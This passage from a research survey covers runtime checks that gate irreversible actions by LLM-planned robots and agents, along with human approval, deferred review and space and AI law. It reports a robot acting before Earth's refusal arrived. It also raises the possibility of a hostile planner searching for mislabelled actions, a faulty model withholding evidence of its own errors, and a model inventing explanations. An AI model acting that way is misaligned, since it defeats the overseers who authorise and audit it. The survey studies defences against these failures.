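where t is the current time. There are few undecided facts at any moment, so the executor can try every combination and order. These are the main measurements available to the rover.

| Measurement | What it settles | Time | Latest start |
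|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment telemetry | Power, breakers, temperature, installed modules | 0 s | None |
| Serial-plate read | Whether a support is empty and, if not, what is on it | 5.7 s | None |
| Held-item check | Which item the gripper is holding | 153.6 s | None |
| Request to Earth | Whether Earth permits the action | 308.5 s | 308.5 s before Earth sets |

The order in which the robot asks Earth for permission and reads the plate can matter. In most of the simulated missions, the last moment to send a request is 616.5 seconds. If the robot still needs both permission and a plate read at 612 seconds, it can do both only by asking first, because reading the plate would take until 617.7 seconds.

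Under the decision-theory rule that Liu and colleagues describe, a machine could skip a measurement that did not seem worth the burden of taking it. AKR minimises the burden of collecting evidence, but always requires the evidence before an irreversible action.

If no set of measurements can settle the facts in time, the robot enters what Huang and colleagues call a certified hold. This hold specifies the blocked action and includes a proof that no method relying only on verified knowledge could carry it out during the rest of the mission. An ordinary safe hold, by contrast, may mean only that the robot has no written procedures left to try. The proof assumes that the robot can, at any time, measure every fact except Earth's permission. It covers only the blocked action, so the robot would stop even if it could complete the mission another way.

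### A repair that needs permission

AKR treats human approval as an ordinary precondition, "Earth has granted permission", so it needs no special procedure for it. The precondition starts as undecided, and the only measurement that can settle it is a request to Earth. If Earth refuses, the precondition is false for the rest of the run.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a power unit, PDU-1, whose breaker has tripped because a module inside has failed. The only spare is unusable. A neighbouring unit that supplies non-critical equipment has working modules of the same type, but that unit has power, so removing a module would destroy its connector. The table shows how the repair proceeds.

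| Proposed step | Type | Executor's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the breaker on PDU-1 | Reversible | Allows it. The breaker trips again within seconds. |
| Ask Earth for permission to take a module from the powered unit | Measurement | Allows it if the reply can arrive before Earth sets. |
| Remove the failed module from PDU-1 | Reversible, because PDU-1 has no power | Allows it while the request is on its way. |
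| Remove a working module from the powered unit | Irreversible | Withholds it, because permission is still undecided. |
| The same removal, after Earth agrees | Irreversible | Allows it once the other preconditions are also verified. |
| Install the module and reset PDU-1 | Reversible | Allows it, and reports success only after measurements show that power is back. |

The median successful repair took 807 seconds, compared with 694 seconds for a robot that removed the module without waiting for the reply. The wait added less than two minutes because the robot did other useful work during most of it.

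When the researchers had Earth refuse, AKR entered a certified hold in all three runs and left the working module in place. Without AKR's rule for irreversible actions, the robot pulled the module before the refusal arrived in two of three runs.

### The safety theorem

Huang and colleagues prove that no irreversible action starts while one of its preconditions is false, whatever the planner proposes and however wrong the inventory is. The theorem depends on an assumption they call frame and measurement soundness. All conclusive measurements must be correct, and physical actions must change only the facts that engineers listed as their effects. Before every action, telemetry must read all facts that can change by themselves, such as a breaker's state, and these facts must not change between that reading and the start of the action.

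The proof shows that the executor's list never contains a false entry. At the start it holds only trusted facts, which are true by assumption. Every later update comes from a measurement or from a judgement after an action. Measurements and conclusive judgements write correct values, while inconclusive judgements write "undecided", which cannot be false because it asserts nothing. Facts that no update touches have not changed. The list therefore stays correct after every step, so if it shows that all preconditions of an irreversible action are true, they are true.

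Engineers have to verify the sensors, the thresholds for a conclusive judgement and the list of effects, and they can test all of these before launch. They don't have to verify the planner's neural network, because the argument doesn't depend on the planner. But the theorem covers only the preconditions that someone wrote down.

A second theorem gives a minimum time that any method relying only on verified knowledge must take before an irreversible action. In the full simulation runs, AKR searched for measurements before an irreversible action 19 times, and in 17 of those cases it took exactly this minimum time, the 5.7 seconds needed for a single plate read.

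### Simulated trials

Huang and colleagues compared AKR with two older rules. One requires verifying every precondition before every action, and the other allows acting on any assumption not known to be false, even when the action is irreversible. They counted an action as hazardous if it was irreversible and one of its preconditions was false when it started.

In 21,000 simplified trials with correct measurements, AKR carried out no hazardous actions, even when every inventory entry was false or the researchers had corrupted every plan that contained an irreversible action. The rule that verifies everything also carried out none. The rule that acts on assumptions carried out a hazardous action in 7.4% to 8.3% of trials, depending on how often the researchers corrupted its plans.

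That range is narrow because the plans were already unsafe without corruption. Of 1,938 uncorrupted plans containing an irreversible action, only 48 included a measurement before it. Replaying all 2,033 trials in which the robot acted hazardously under this rule showed that in 1,405 it had never checked the false precondition. In another 616 it had checked but got an inconclusive result. A false inventory entry caused the remaining 12.

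They also ran 28,000 trials of the PDU-1 repair in which Earth refused half the requests. AKR never removed the module before Earth replied. The rule that acts on assumptions removed it before the reply in all but one trial, including 14,169 trials in which Earth would have refused.

### Tests with a language model

The full simulation runs used a detailed physical model of the rover and its surroundings, with the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as planner. In 58 runs under AKR, the planner proposed an irreversible action with an undecided precondition 19 times, and the researchers inserted four more such proposals. The executor withheld all 23, and no run contained a hazardous action. Zero failures in 23 proposals would by themselves be consistent with a true failure rate as high as 12%, so the theorem is much stronger evidence than the count.

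The rule that acts on assumptions let through all 21 unverified irreversible actions it faced, and eight of them were hazardous. In six of those, the robot handed over cargo onto an occupied stand, and the cargo ended up on the ground, where the robot could not pick it up. The other 13 would have been harmless, so AKR also holds back many safe actions. In most cases, it has to do an extra plate read as a result.

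The table compares the three rules on nine missions, with three runs per mission. Each mission includes an unexpected fault, an obstacle or a wrong inventory. The time ratio is the length of a run divided by that of the fastest successful run on the same mission, and a failed run counts as infinitely long.

| | AKR | Verifies everything | Acts on assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs, of 27 | 25 | 25 | 24 |
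| Median time ratio | 1.10 | 1.50 | 1.13 |
| Median mission time | 991 s | 1,098 s | 801 s |
| Median number of physical actions | 24 | 32 | 21 |
| Sets of measurements before irreversible actions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Sets of measurements before reversible actions | 0 | 21 | 0 |

AKR took the same number of precautions before irreversible actions as the rule that verifies everything, and saved time on other actions. The extra measurements took only 69 seconds across all 27 runs, so most of the delay probably came from the extra movements around them.

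Verifying everything can also trap a robot. A robot holding an item it cannot identify must empty its gripper before it can read a plate, but it can only put the item on a support confirmed to be free, and confirming that requires reading a plate. In the simplified trials with correct measurements, 328 runs under this rule hit the limit on planner calls, and in 319 of them the robot did not know whether it was holding an item or which item it was. AKR can try putting the item down because it treats placing as reversible.

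A short measurement can cause a long delay if the robot is not ready to take it. In one delivery, the robot had already picked up the cargo when the executor requested a 5.7-second plate read. Putting the cargo back, reading the plate and picking the cargo up again took about eight minutes. AKR requires the measurement but does not make the planner plan for it early.

Huang and colleagues also tested two systems representing the autonomy that has flown in space. One, PLEXIL, follows hand-written procedures, and the other adds a planning program called EUROPA. Neither completed any of the seven missions with an unexpected fault or obstacle, while AKR completed 20 of 21 runs on them. Once engineers knew the problem and had revised the procedures for the six simpler missions, PLEXIL completed four and the EUROPA system completed all six. The revisions took about 39 minutes for PLEXIL and just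 under four hours for the EUROPA system. On routine deliveries, both systems took less than eight minutes, while AKR took 20.

### Wrong sensors and a stopped clock

The theorem assumes correct measurements, so the researchers also tested AKR with errors added to some of them. AKR carried out no hazardous action in 5,000 trials with error rates from 0.1% to 2%. Hazardous actions occurred in 2 of 1,000 trials at a 5% error rate and in 4 of 1,000 at 10%. They were rare because an error is dangerous only if it makes a false precondition of an irreversible action look true.

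In the full simulation, 0.72% of sensor values were wrong overall. The error rate was 0.57% for plate reads but 4.69% for camera readings of whether the gripper held something, which is close to the level at which hazardous actions appeared.

The trials also drew each error independently, so they left out errors that sensors share. At the lunar pole, for example, the Sun stays near the horizon, and one long shadow could fall across several labels. Huang and colleagues kept the Sun at a fixed angle of 12 degrees, and they list shadows and correlated errors as the next things to test.

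They also stopped the mission clock whenever the language model was working. A typical call took 16 seconds, and the calls in a typical AKR run totaled 744 seconds. With the clock running, some requests to Earth would probably have missed the 616.5-second deadline. One simulated fault made an overheated unit trip again 30 seconds after a reset, so the model could have answered only once before the next trip. The safety theorem holds however slow the model is, because the executor checks the facts and the clock just before each action, but slower answers would mean more holds and fewer completed repairs.

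All of these tests ran in simulation, with a single language model. They show that the rules and the software work as designed. A real rover's sensors might fail in ways the simulator does not include.

### Evidence that expires

AKR assumes that facts not covered by telemetry change only when the robot changes them, so a plate reading from an hour ago still counts as knowledge. This is reasonable on a deserted part of the Moon, but an undersea vehicle's position fix may be useless after a few minutes in a current.

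He and Yu (2026), in *Before Agents Act*, give each piece of evidence an expiry time and schedule the measurements so that all of them are still valid when the action runs. The schedule works only if

finish of the last check + preparation + length of the action + clock error ≤ earliest expiry.

Their example is again the promotion of a backup database, which here needs three checks:

| Check | Takes | Stays valid for |
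|---|---|---|
| Layout of the database cluster | 1.2 s | 30 s |
| How far the backup lags behind the main server | 1.2 s | 5 s |
| Whether the failed server is safely isolated | 6.0 s | 10 s |

If the software runs the checks in this order, the lag reading is ready at 2.4 seconds and expires at 7.4. The isolation check doesn't finish until 8.4, so the software still can't act after running every check. He and Yu's scheduler works backwards from the planned action. It starts the isolation check at 1.2 seconds and the lag reading at 6.0, so both finish at 7.2 seconds with everything still valid.

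They compared this backward scheduler with one that starts every check as soon as it can, using 1,200 computer-generated cases. The backward scheduler produced valid evidence in 1,075 cases and the other in 647. Expired evidence caused 12 failures with the backward scheduler and 440 with the other. In the remaining 113 cases, both schedulers correctly found that no schedule would work. The advantage shrank when evidence lasted longer. In a smaller test with lifetimes 50% longer, the backward scheduler succeeded in all 30 cases and the other in 23.

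Better scheduling lets the machine act more often, but the safety comes from a separate gate that rejects expired evidence. The gate can still accept evidence that has become false, for example if the power fails one second after a reading that is valid for five seconds. The expiry time therefore has to be shorter than the time in which the condition could change, so setting it requires knowing how quickly that can happen.

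He and Yu did not model the wait for human approval, which is the longest wait in AKR's repair. Suppose a reading stays valid for 300 seconds and permission takes 308.5 seconds to arrive. If the robot takes the reading and then asks Earth, the reading expires before the answer comes. If it asks first and takes the reading in the last few seconds of the wait, the reading and the permission are valid at the same time. He and Yu note that the machine would need to check the evidence again after the approval and decide again whether to proceed. If the new reading differed from what the operator saw, the old approval might no longer apply.

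Some measurements are themselves risky. To test whether a database could recover from a failed change, software may have to freeze the database's storage, which can disrupt the service. Because of this risk, He and Yu treat such a test as an action that needs its own evidence. They require every test to be less risky than the action it supports, so the chain of tests cannot loop and ends in harmless readings.

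AKR has no such rule and assumes that measurements change nothing. Its held-item check does not fully fit that assumption, because the robot has to put the item down, read its plate and pick it up again, and could drop it in the process.

### Checking that an action worked

A false belief that an earlier step succeeded can also lead to a bad irreversible action. *RegenHarness* (Wang, Jie and colleagues, 2026) focuses on this problem. Its software separates observed facts, such as a position reading, from committed facts, such as "the robot has reached the storage area". The software commits a fact only if a verifier finds that the evidence meets the conditions set for that step, so a robot's report that it has finished is not enough. The verifier does not see the planner's conclusion, so it cannot simply repeat it.

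The verdict can be satisfied, violated, ambiguous, stale or unsafe, and the task continues only if it is "satisfied". The software ties each verdict to one attempt at one step, so proof that the robot arrived at one place can't count for a later trip somewhere else. If a confirmation is lost on a bad link and the same command arrives twice, the software returns the record of the first attempt instead of starting the action again.

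A test on a real four-legged robot shows why a completion check should consider where the robot has been as well as where it is. The robot walked an 18.8-metre circuit that ended where it began. It started 0.23 m from the goal, and the software counted anything within 0.40 m as an arrival, so a check on position alone would have passed before the robot moved. The actual check also required evidence that the robot had left, and it passed only after the robot had gone as far as 6.2 m away and come back.

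In another run, the robot took a spoken request, walked to a storage area, photographed it, sent a report and returned, all in about four and a half minutes. These runs are demonstrations, and although Wang and colleagues describe a controlled comparison with and without the evidence checks, they report no results from it. It is therefore unknown how many false completions the checks prevent.

AKR and RegenHarness both judge the effects of an action from sensor data, and both allow an inconclusive answer. Unlike AKR, RegenHarness has no theorem about irreversible actions and applies the same standard of proof to every step. But it has run on a physical robot.

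### Harm from a series of permitted steps

Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, objects to any control that judges actions one at a time, because each step can look harmless while the whole sequence causes harm, as in the medical flight that picked up ammunition on the way. *SEAM* (2026) tests computer-using agents on this problem with tasks in which the instruction and each page are harmless alone but harmful together. For example, an agent could be told to order almond biscuits when one page mentions a guest's nut allergy, another lists the ingredients and a third shows who the biscuits are for. The risk arises at the final confirmation, which comes after at least ten steps.

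AKR partly addresses this objection because its preconditions describe the state of the world when the irreversible action starts, regardless of which steps led there. If "the recipient can safely eat this" were a precondition of confirming the order, the executor would withhold the order until a measurement had settled it, but without that precondition the order would go through. The objection then depends on whether engineers can foresee the harmful combinations.

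Checks that apply only to irreversible actions can miss some harm, because harm can also build up without any such action. In one of AKR's own test runs, the planner kept proposing other steps and did not suggest asking Earth for permission until 723.5 seconds, well past the 616.5-second deadline. The executor had allowed every earlier step, and together they used up the only chance to ask. The robot entered a certified hold, which was safe but left the repair undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of which agent actions can be rolled back, leaves the time an agent has spent out of its model because nobody can recover it. Spent battery charge is much the same if the robot cannot recharge.

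A system could also judge each proposed action against everything that came before it. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) does this for groups of software agents, considering the action's target, its content, the session so far and where the data came from. A rover could similarly keep running totals of the time and power it has used, and refuse an otherwise reversible trip that would leave too little time to contact Earth or too little power to return.

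The check must also come at the right time. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) lists "misplaced checkpoints" among its risks, meaning reviews that come before the wrong step or after turning back is no longer practical. A rover that drives down a loose slope to reach a drilling site may get stuck before it requests permission to drill.

### Labelling actions correctly

AKR applies its strict rule only to actions that engineers have labelled irreversible. Labelling an irreversible action as reversible is the much more serious mistake, because the robot may then carry it out on a guess, and the theorem's guarantee does not cover that case. The opposite mistake makes the robot waste time on measurements or stop when it could have continued.

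In the full simulation runs, for example, picking up and placing items counted as reversible because the robot can normally pick up what it has put down. But it dropped items 10 times in 196 attempts, and in five of the 58 AKR runs an item ended up where the robot couldn't retrieve it. Those five runs failed, but none counted as hazardous because the action that went wrong was not on the irreversible list.

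An action can also be reversible in one situation and irreversible in another. Huang and colleagues handle this for the power modules by treating one action as two. Pulling a module from an unpowered unit is a reversible swap, and pulling it from a powered unit is an irreversible removal. Telemetry shows which applies. Driving is harder to split this way. It is reversible on firm ground but not in sand like the patch that trapped Spirit, and a rover may not be able to tell which it is on until it is stuck.

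In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried a more detailed labelling method for language-model agents that serve customers. For each tool, people write down how an agent could undo its effect. Before the agent acts, the software searches for a way to undo the action and scores it from 0 to 1. A full reversal scores close to 1, a cancellation with a fee scores less, and an action that can't be undone scores 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the software blocks anything below 0.80.

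The researchers tested six models in three simulated businesses and scored how well the agents completed their tasks. The software improved the average score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. It helped four of the six models with airline bookings, but five of the six did worse in the shop, where the software often blocked returns and exchanges. Returns may be hard to undo, but customers are usually entitled to make them.

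The labels may not have helped even with the airline. A version that blocked nearly every change raised one model's score by 0.087, while the full version raised it by 0.080. The study did not record which blocked actions would have caused harm, so its results don't show how often the labels were right. Kang and colleagues warn that the software can wrongly approve an action if someone forgets to mark it as irreversible and the file still lists a way to undo it.

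An unreliable planner makes wrong labels more dangerous. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a fixed check on each action before an agent takes it, and assumes that the agent makes mistakes but does not try to evade the check. AKR's theorem holds without this assumption, as long as the labels are right. If a label is wrong, a planner that tries many routes to its goal could come across the mislabelled action by chance, and a hostile planner could search for it.

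Labelling every doubtful action as irreversible would reduce this risk. But the more actions engineers label this way, the closer AKR comes to the rule that verifies everything, which makes missions longer and leaves robots unable to put anything down. Engineers can also make an action reversible by giving the robot a way to undo it. Huang and colleagues plan to add a skill for picking items up from the lunar soil, which would let the robot recover from some of the drops that ended its runs.

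## Human review after contact returns, and what checks cannot decide

People write the limits, labels and preconditions that onboard checks apply, and they often learn whether they chose well only when contact returns. Deferred review lets them find out what the machine did and change its permissions before the next outage. This review depends on what the machine recorded and which records get through the link.

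### What to record

The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* proposes "deferred accountability" for US military satellites. A satellite would record every decision it made while out of contact, and cryptography would protect the record from later changes so that commanders could audit it. But a secure record can still contain a wrong sensor reading, so reviewers also need to know what each decision was based on. Eurasia Review recommends linking each decision to the rule that allowed it, the sensor data, the software version and the machine's resources at the time. If a rover crossed a slope it should have avoided, these details would help a reviewer tell whether the rule or the tilt reading was wrong.

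In Kratos' podcast interview *How Is Space Law Adapting to Autonomous Missions?*, the space lawyer Jesús Bernal Allende distinguishes explaining a decision from tracing it. A complex model's decision may be impossible to explain in plain language, but Bernal Allende thinks operators must always be able to trace it by reconstructing what happened from logs, inputs and the model version. A court might ask, for example, whether the same inputs would give the same result again, or whether the data were already out of date when the machine used them. A language model's answers can vary between runs, so engineers would also have to log its exact output and settings.

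Bernal Allende would presume a decision invalid if its logs were missing or corrupted, unless someone proved otherwise. That would give companies a strong reason to keep good logs, but it could be harsh on an operator whose machine lost its logs in the accident under review.

Detailed logging can also slow a machine down in an emergency. Anderson (2026), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, surveyed astronauts and analog astronauts, who take part in simulated missions on the ground. One respondent suggested keeping a minimal log during urgent decisions and having the model explain them later. But a model can invent a plausible reason, so reviewers would still have to compare its explanation with the data logged at the time.

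### What to send first

When a link is too slow for the full record, the machine has to choose what to send, and a faulty model can leave out the evidence of its own mistakes. *Orbit-AWARE* (Geng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for satellites that photograph disasters. An onboard model scores each image, and the satellite sends the highest-scoring ones first. If the model becomes less accurate, it may rank important images too low or fill the link with unimportant ones. The images that would reveal the problem then stay on the satellite, which may delete them.

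In the proposed design, the satellite keeps a protected sample of images chosen without using the model's scores. It enlarges this sample as soon as its monitors suggest that the ranking may be wrong, before anyone has confirmed a fault. At the next contact, it sends a short summary of the problem with representative images. People on the ground label the images, train a corrected model and send it back. The satellite tests the new model before using it to choose what to send or delete.

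Geng and colleagues tested the design by replaying 577 images of a California wildfire, 130 of which showed badly damaged or destroyed buildings. They arranged the images so that the original model's ranking grew steadily worse. The link could carry only 58 of them.

| Method | Images of badly damaged buildings delivered |
|---|---|
| Ideal choice, with the correct labels known | 54 |
| Orbit-AWARE | 40 |
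| Fixed response after detecting a change | 35 |
| Original ranking throughout | 32 |
| Constant share reserved for images chosen without the model | 28 |

Reserving a constant share of the link delivered the fewest useful images, so collecting evidence for later review can mean fewer useful images. Orbit-AWARE activated its protection in the third of 18 time windows, while the fixed response, which had a built-in delay, started in the 17th. The gain of five images comes from a single replay with an artificial order, so it is weak evidence of how much the design would help in orbit.

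### Learning from late labels

The same test shows how hard it can be to judge a new model from the images that happen to reach the ground. Geng and colleagues measured how well each model separated important images from unimportant ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The system accepted a retrained model only if its score on the delivered images was no more than 0.05 below the original's. After 48 images, it rejected a retrained model that scored 0.107 lower. After 58 images, it accepted another that scored 0.033 lower.

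In the researchers' own audit, both retrained models did better than the original, scoring 0.651 and 0.696 against 0.631. Tests on the delivered images had wrongly suggested that both were worse. One likely reason is that these images were unrepresentative, since 69% showed serious damage, compared with 23% of the full set. By the time the system accepted the better retrained model, the satellite had used up its transmission allowance, so the model had no more images to choose in this test.

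Geng and colleagues suggest also using late labels to recalibrate the onboard monitors, but leave this to future work. Suppose people later review 58 randomly chosen outputs that raised no alarm and find that nine were wrong. The estimated error rate among such outputs is then about 16%, give or take 9 percentage points. Engineers could replay the labelled cases with a lower alarm threshold to see how many more errors it would catch and how many false alarms it would add.

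Late labels could also update a conformal threshold like the one in KnowNo, for instance after a rover moves from rocky ground to dunes, but the newly labelled scenes must be typical of those the rover now meets. If the rover sends only scenes in which it asked for help, they will be harder than usual, and the new threshold will make it ask too often.

### Reconciling records and permissions

When contact returns, operators may have an outdated record of the machine, and outdated orders may be waiting for it. Eurasia Review recommends that operators compare their records with the machine's before any important new command takes effect. The comparison should show which commands the machine carried out or rejected, how it is now configured, which permissions have expired, and whether old orders conflict with what it has done since.

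The Bundle Protocol, a standard for networks with long delays and frequent outages, stores messages until it can deliver them and can discard those that have expired. But an unexpired command can still be wrong if the rover has moved since the operator sent it. The operator could attach the rover's expected position and heading to the command, so that the rover's software rejects it if either differs.

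Both sides need a precise mandate to decide which permissions remain valid. Eurasia Review recommends that it specify the permitted area or route, the kinds of action allowed, the scientific priorities, the reserves the machine must not use, how the machine may recover from problems, and which decisions need new approval. A rover that loses its position and recovers it through approved checks can continue along its permitted route. It would need new approval to enter unassessed ground, even if its position is certain. A mandate can also be too narrow. If the rover needs new approval to observe brief events, they may be over before Earth can reply.

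Operators may struggle to write a complete mandate in advance. For *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (2021), Chan, Argueta and colleagues interviewed ten people who worked on the Curiosity and Perseverance rovers. Scientists began with rough ideas, engineers explained what the rover could do with the power and time available, and both groups revised the plan as new data arrived. The team worked out its goals through this negotiation, whereas research on autonomous planning often assumes that people can state their goals fully at the start.

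Chan and colleagues also expect that operators who delegate more decisions to a spacecraft will know less about its state while it carries out a plan. The interviews covered planning for rovers that normally stayed close to their instructions, so they do not show how well people would review a more independent machine. But they suggest that operators should keep their own log, including why they wanted an observation and what they gave up for it. Otherwise, a reviewer could confirm that the rover had followed its mandate without knowing whether it had done what the team wanted.

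### Asking a machine why

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a system, not yet built, that would answer operators' questions about a robot's choices. Its example is a rover that measures radiation in a store of nuclear waste. One program uses explicit beliefs, such as "there is an obstacle between A and B", to choose among plans that people wrote in advance. A second program, the Explainer, stores those beliefs, the sensor data behind them and the reasons for each choice.

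If an operator asks why the rover went to point C instead of point B, the Explainer finds the stored belief about the obstacle and the rule against collisions. It can also show the image the belief was based on, so the operator can check whether the belief was right.

A nuclear inspector might instead ask, "Why can't you go to point X?" The rover has never tried, so the log has no record of an attempt. The Explainer therefore runs the instruction through the decision program without moving the rover and reports which condition failed, such as point X being too close to a drum of waste. Inspectors could test other safety rules the same way, including in a simulator before the rover enters the store.

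These explanations are more reliable than a language model's account of itself because they come from the rules and beliefs that determined the choice. But those beliefs can be false. If a vision program mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, the explanation will include an obstacle, and the operator will have to spot the error in the image. A dry run has the same weakness. If a drum is missing from the rover's map, a route past that drum could look safe in the dry run.

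Even with a perfect explanation of an irreversible action, reviewers can at most prevent a repeat. If a robot at the lunar pole ruined one connector a day during a 13.4-day outage, it would ruin 13 before anyone on Earth learned of the first. A mandate could limit the damage by allowing each kind of irreversible action only once per outage.

### Whether evidence can replace approval

In the lunar repair example, the robot treats Earth's permission as a fact that only a reply can establish. People disagree about whether evidence should be enough for the robot to remove the working module if it has verified everything else but no reply can arrive.

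The case for going ahead is that an operator would have asked for the same facts, including whether the only spare is unusable, whether the neighbouring unit supplies only non-critical equipment, and whether its module fits. The robot can get more recent information about them than anyone on Earth can. Human approval would add delay and perhaps little protection, given how often participants in the coding study missed silent defects. People would still have a role, because they decided beforehand which facts would justify the removal.

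Bernal Allende argues that when signals take 20 minutes each way, people can supervise autonomous systems only by setting constraints beforehand and examining the record afterwards. In the Kratos interview, Bernal Allende also says that legitimacy should rest on evidence rather than authority. States and operators would remain liable for damage, whether a person or a program made the decision.

The opposing argument is that approval also supplies authority, a judgement of what is worth risking, and someone accountable for the result. Reviewers on Earth could accept every measurement and still refuse, perhaps because the neighbouring unit belongs to another team. In Anderson's example, software finds a manoeuvre that avoids space debris but adds several months to a crew's journey. Even if every figure is correct, the crew might prefer another option with a slightly higher risk of collision.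 With more accurate measurements, they would know how large each risk was but would still have to decide which one to accept.

Philosophers and lawyers discuss this problem under the name "meaningful human control", a term that spread through the debate over autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes it as a combination of understanding the system, being able to intervene, and being able to trace responsibility to people, but acknowledges that the term has no agreed definition. An evidence check can help people understand the system and leave a trail for investigators, but it does not make anyone responsible.

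Both sides accept that people can exercise authority in advance, so they are closer than they first appear. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, argue that human judgement must define military command, but they count authority over a system's design as meaningful involvement. Suppose the managers of the lunar outpost have ruled that a robot may take a module from the neighbouring unit if PDU-1 fails. They have already authorised the action and judged it worthwhile, and they can answer for the rule. Verified facts then show that the rule applies.

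If nobody has considered the trade-off, however, evidence about the equipment cannot settle it. The interviews with Mars operators suggest this will happen often on exploratory missions, where teams work out what they want as they go. Waiting can also do harm, for instance if the failed unit powers something essential. People therefore need to decide in advance what the robot should do when it has the facts but no permission, and they should be accountable for that choice too.

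Bernal Allende proposes a fund that would compensate victims before anyone assigned blame. It would help with the loss, but victims might still want to know who thought the risk was acceptable.

Anderson's survey gives some idea of what crews prefer. Of the 123 people invited from NASA's astronaut and analog-astronaut offices, 25 completed it. None favoured fully autonomous decisions, and nearly all wanted a person to be able to override the system at any time. The reported margin of error is about 17.6 percentage points. Even a random sample of 25 could have missed everyone who favoured full autonomy if they made up about one in ten of the 123. Respondents also chose whether to take part, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

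One survey respondent wrote that a computer cannot make a decision because nobody can hold it accountable. Another would be more comfortable with a system that had outperformed people in tests, even if it could not explain every decision. The survey concerned spacecraft with a crew on board who could override the software, so it shows little about what operators would want for an uncrewed machine out of contact.

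### The use of force

Evidence is hardest to accept in place of human approval when a machine might kill someone. The law of war prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Sensors may help estimate how many people are near a target, but no measurement can determine how many deaths would be excessive. A mistake cannot be undone, and if no commander judged that attack, it may be unclear who should answer for it. The Space Review argues that commanders can let satellites act independently but cannot delegate their responsibility.

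The strongest reply is that human approval can be a formality, and that people can die while a system waits for it. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an article from the US policy group ARI, describes a hypothetical naval officer whose screen recommends an attack with 94% confidence. The officer has time to read the score but not to ask whether the evidence behind it is about the right vessel. The system then logs the approval as human control. Other weapons destroy incoming rockets in seconds or less, too quickly for a person to approve each shot.

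US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but ARI objects that the policy does not define those levels. The article proposes a minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to attack people or vehicles and the attack. Commanders could waive the minimum when necessary, and it would not apply to weapons that intercept incoming projectiles.

The five-second figure comes partly from studies of drivers taking back control of automated cars. Drivers given less than about three seconds were not aware enough of their surroundings, and their awareness improved with up to about seven seconds. This is thin support, because noticing a hazard on the road is easier than judging whether to kill someone. ARI also cites the downing of an allied Tornado aircraft in the Iraq War, when a missile operator had less than ten seconds between detecting the target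 and the missile hitting it. Five seconds may be enough to notice an obvious mistake, but probably not to examine the evidence. The rule would also not help when jamming cuts off contact with a weapon, because the weapon then has to follow its instructions for lost contact.

The exception for incoming rockets is easier to defend because people can decide in advance that destroying a rocket in flight is acceptable. The machine then mainly has to check that the object is a rocket. Many other attacks require a new judgement each time.

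An article in The Space Review gives the example of an early-warning satellite that can move away or use a countermeasure when another spacecraft approaches quickly. The article attributes the slowness of human approval to signal travel time, but a radio signal takes only about 0.12 seconds to reach a satellite in geosynchronous orbit. Most of the delay would come from analysing the threat and getting approval, or from jamming. Commanders could reasonably authorise an evasive move in advance. But a countermeasure might start an international crisis, and the distance to the other spacecraft does not show whether that risk is worth taking.

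Annett and Giordano want mandatory human checkpoints before a system escalates beyond set thresholds. During an outage, nobody can clear a checkpoint, so it would stop the machine from escalating. That may mean losing a satellite, and whoever sets the thresholds has to accept that in advance.

### What the law requires

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes countries responsible for their national activities in space. Under Article VI, the activities of companies and other non-governmental bodies require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state.

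Bernal Allende thinks this duty made sense when people checked on spacecraft regularly, but no longer fits thousands of satellites that make their own decisions. Eurasia Review argues that Article VI leaves the design of autonomy open and does not require constant control from Earth. The wording supports Eurasia Review's reading, because the duty falls on states and concerns what companies do, and the treaty has no rule about operators watching machines.

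A mission without commands from Earth, such as AstroForge's Autonomy-1, could therefore be compatible with Article VI. But a government that licensed such a mission and then ignored it would hardly be providing continuing supervision. Eurasia Review suggests that companies declare before launch which decisions the spacecraft may make, when those permissions expire, how engineers tested the exceptions, and what records the spacecraft will send back. That would give the government something to supervise even when nobody can send a command in time.

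Article VII makes the states involved in a launch liable for damage to other countries, and Article VIII leaves jurisdiction and control with the state that registered the spacecraft. This control is a legal power that the state keeps even if the spacecraft stops responding. The treaty therefore ensures that some government is answerable to other countries for the damage, but it does not identify the person who judged the risk acceptable.

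*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act deals more directly with operators. It requires designers of high-risk AI systems to ensure that people can oversee the systems effectively "during the period in which they are in use". As far as is appropriate and proportionate, people must be able to monitor the systems, override their output and stop them in a safe state.

Deferred review alone would be hard to reconcile with that wording, because it happens after the machine has acted. But Article 14 also requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, and allows designers to build them into the system. A machine might comply if it had strict limits, an automatic safe hold and live monitoring whenever the link works. No court has ruled on this, because Article 14 does not apply yet.

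The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirement, which will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already in use by those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

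Article 14 will not apply directly to many remote machines. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, and the 2026 regulation moved machinery to the part of Annex I that relies mainly on each industry's own rules. Civil aviation is in that part too. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, regulators must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write aviation rules for AI safety components. Those regulators will then decide what human oversight means when an aircraft loses its link.
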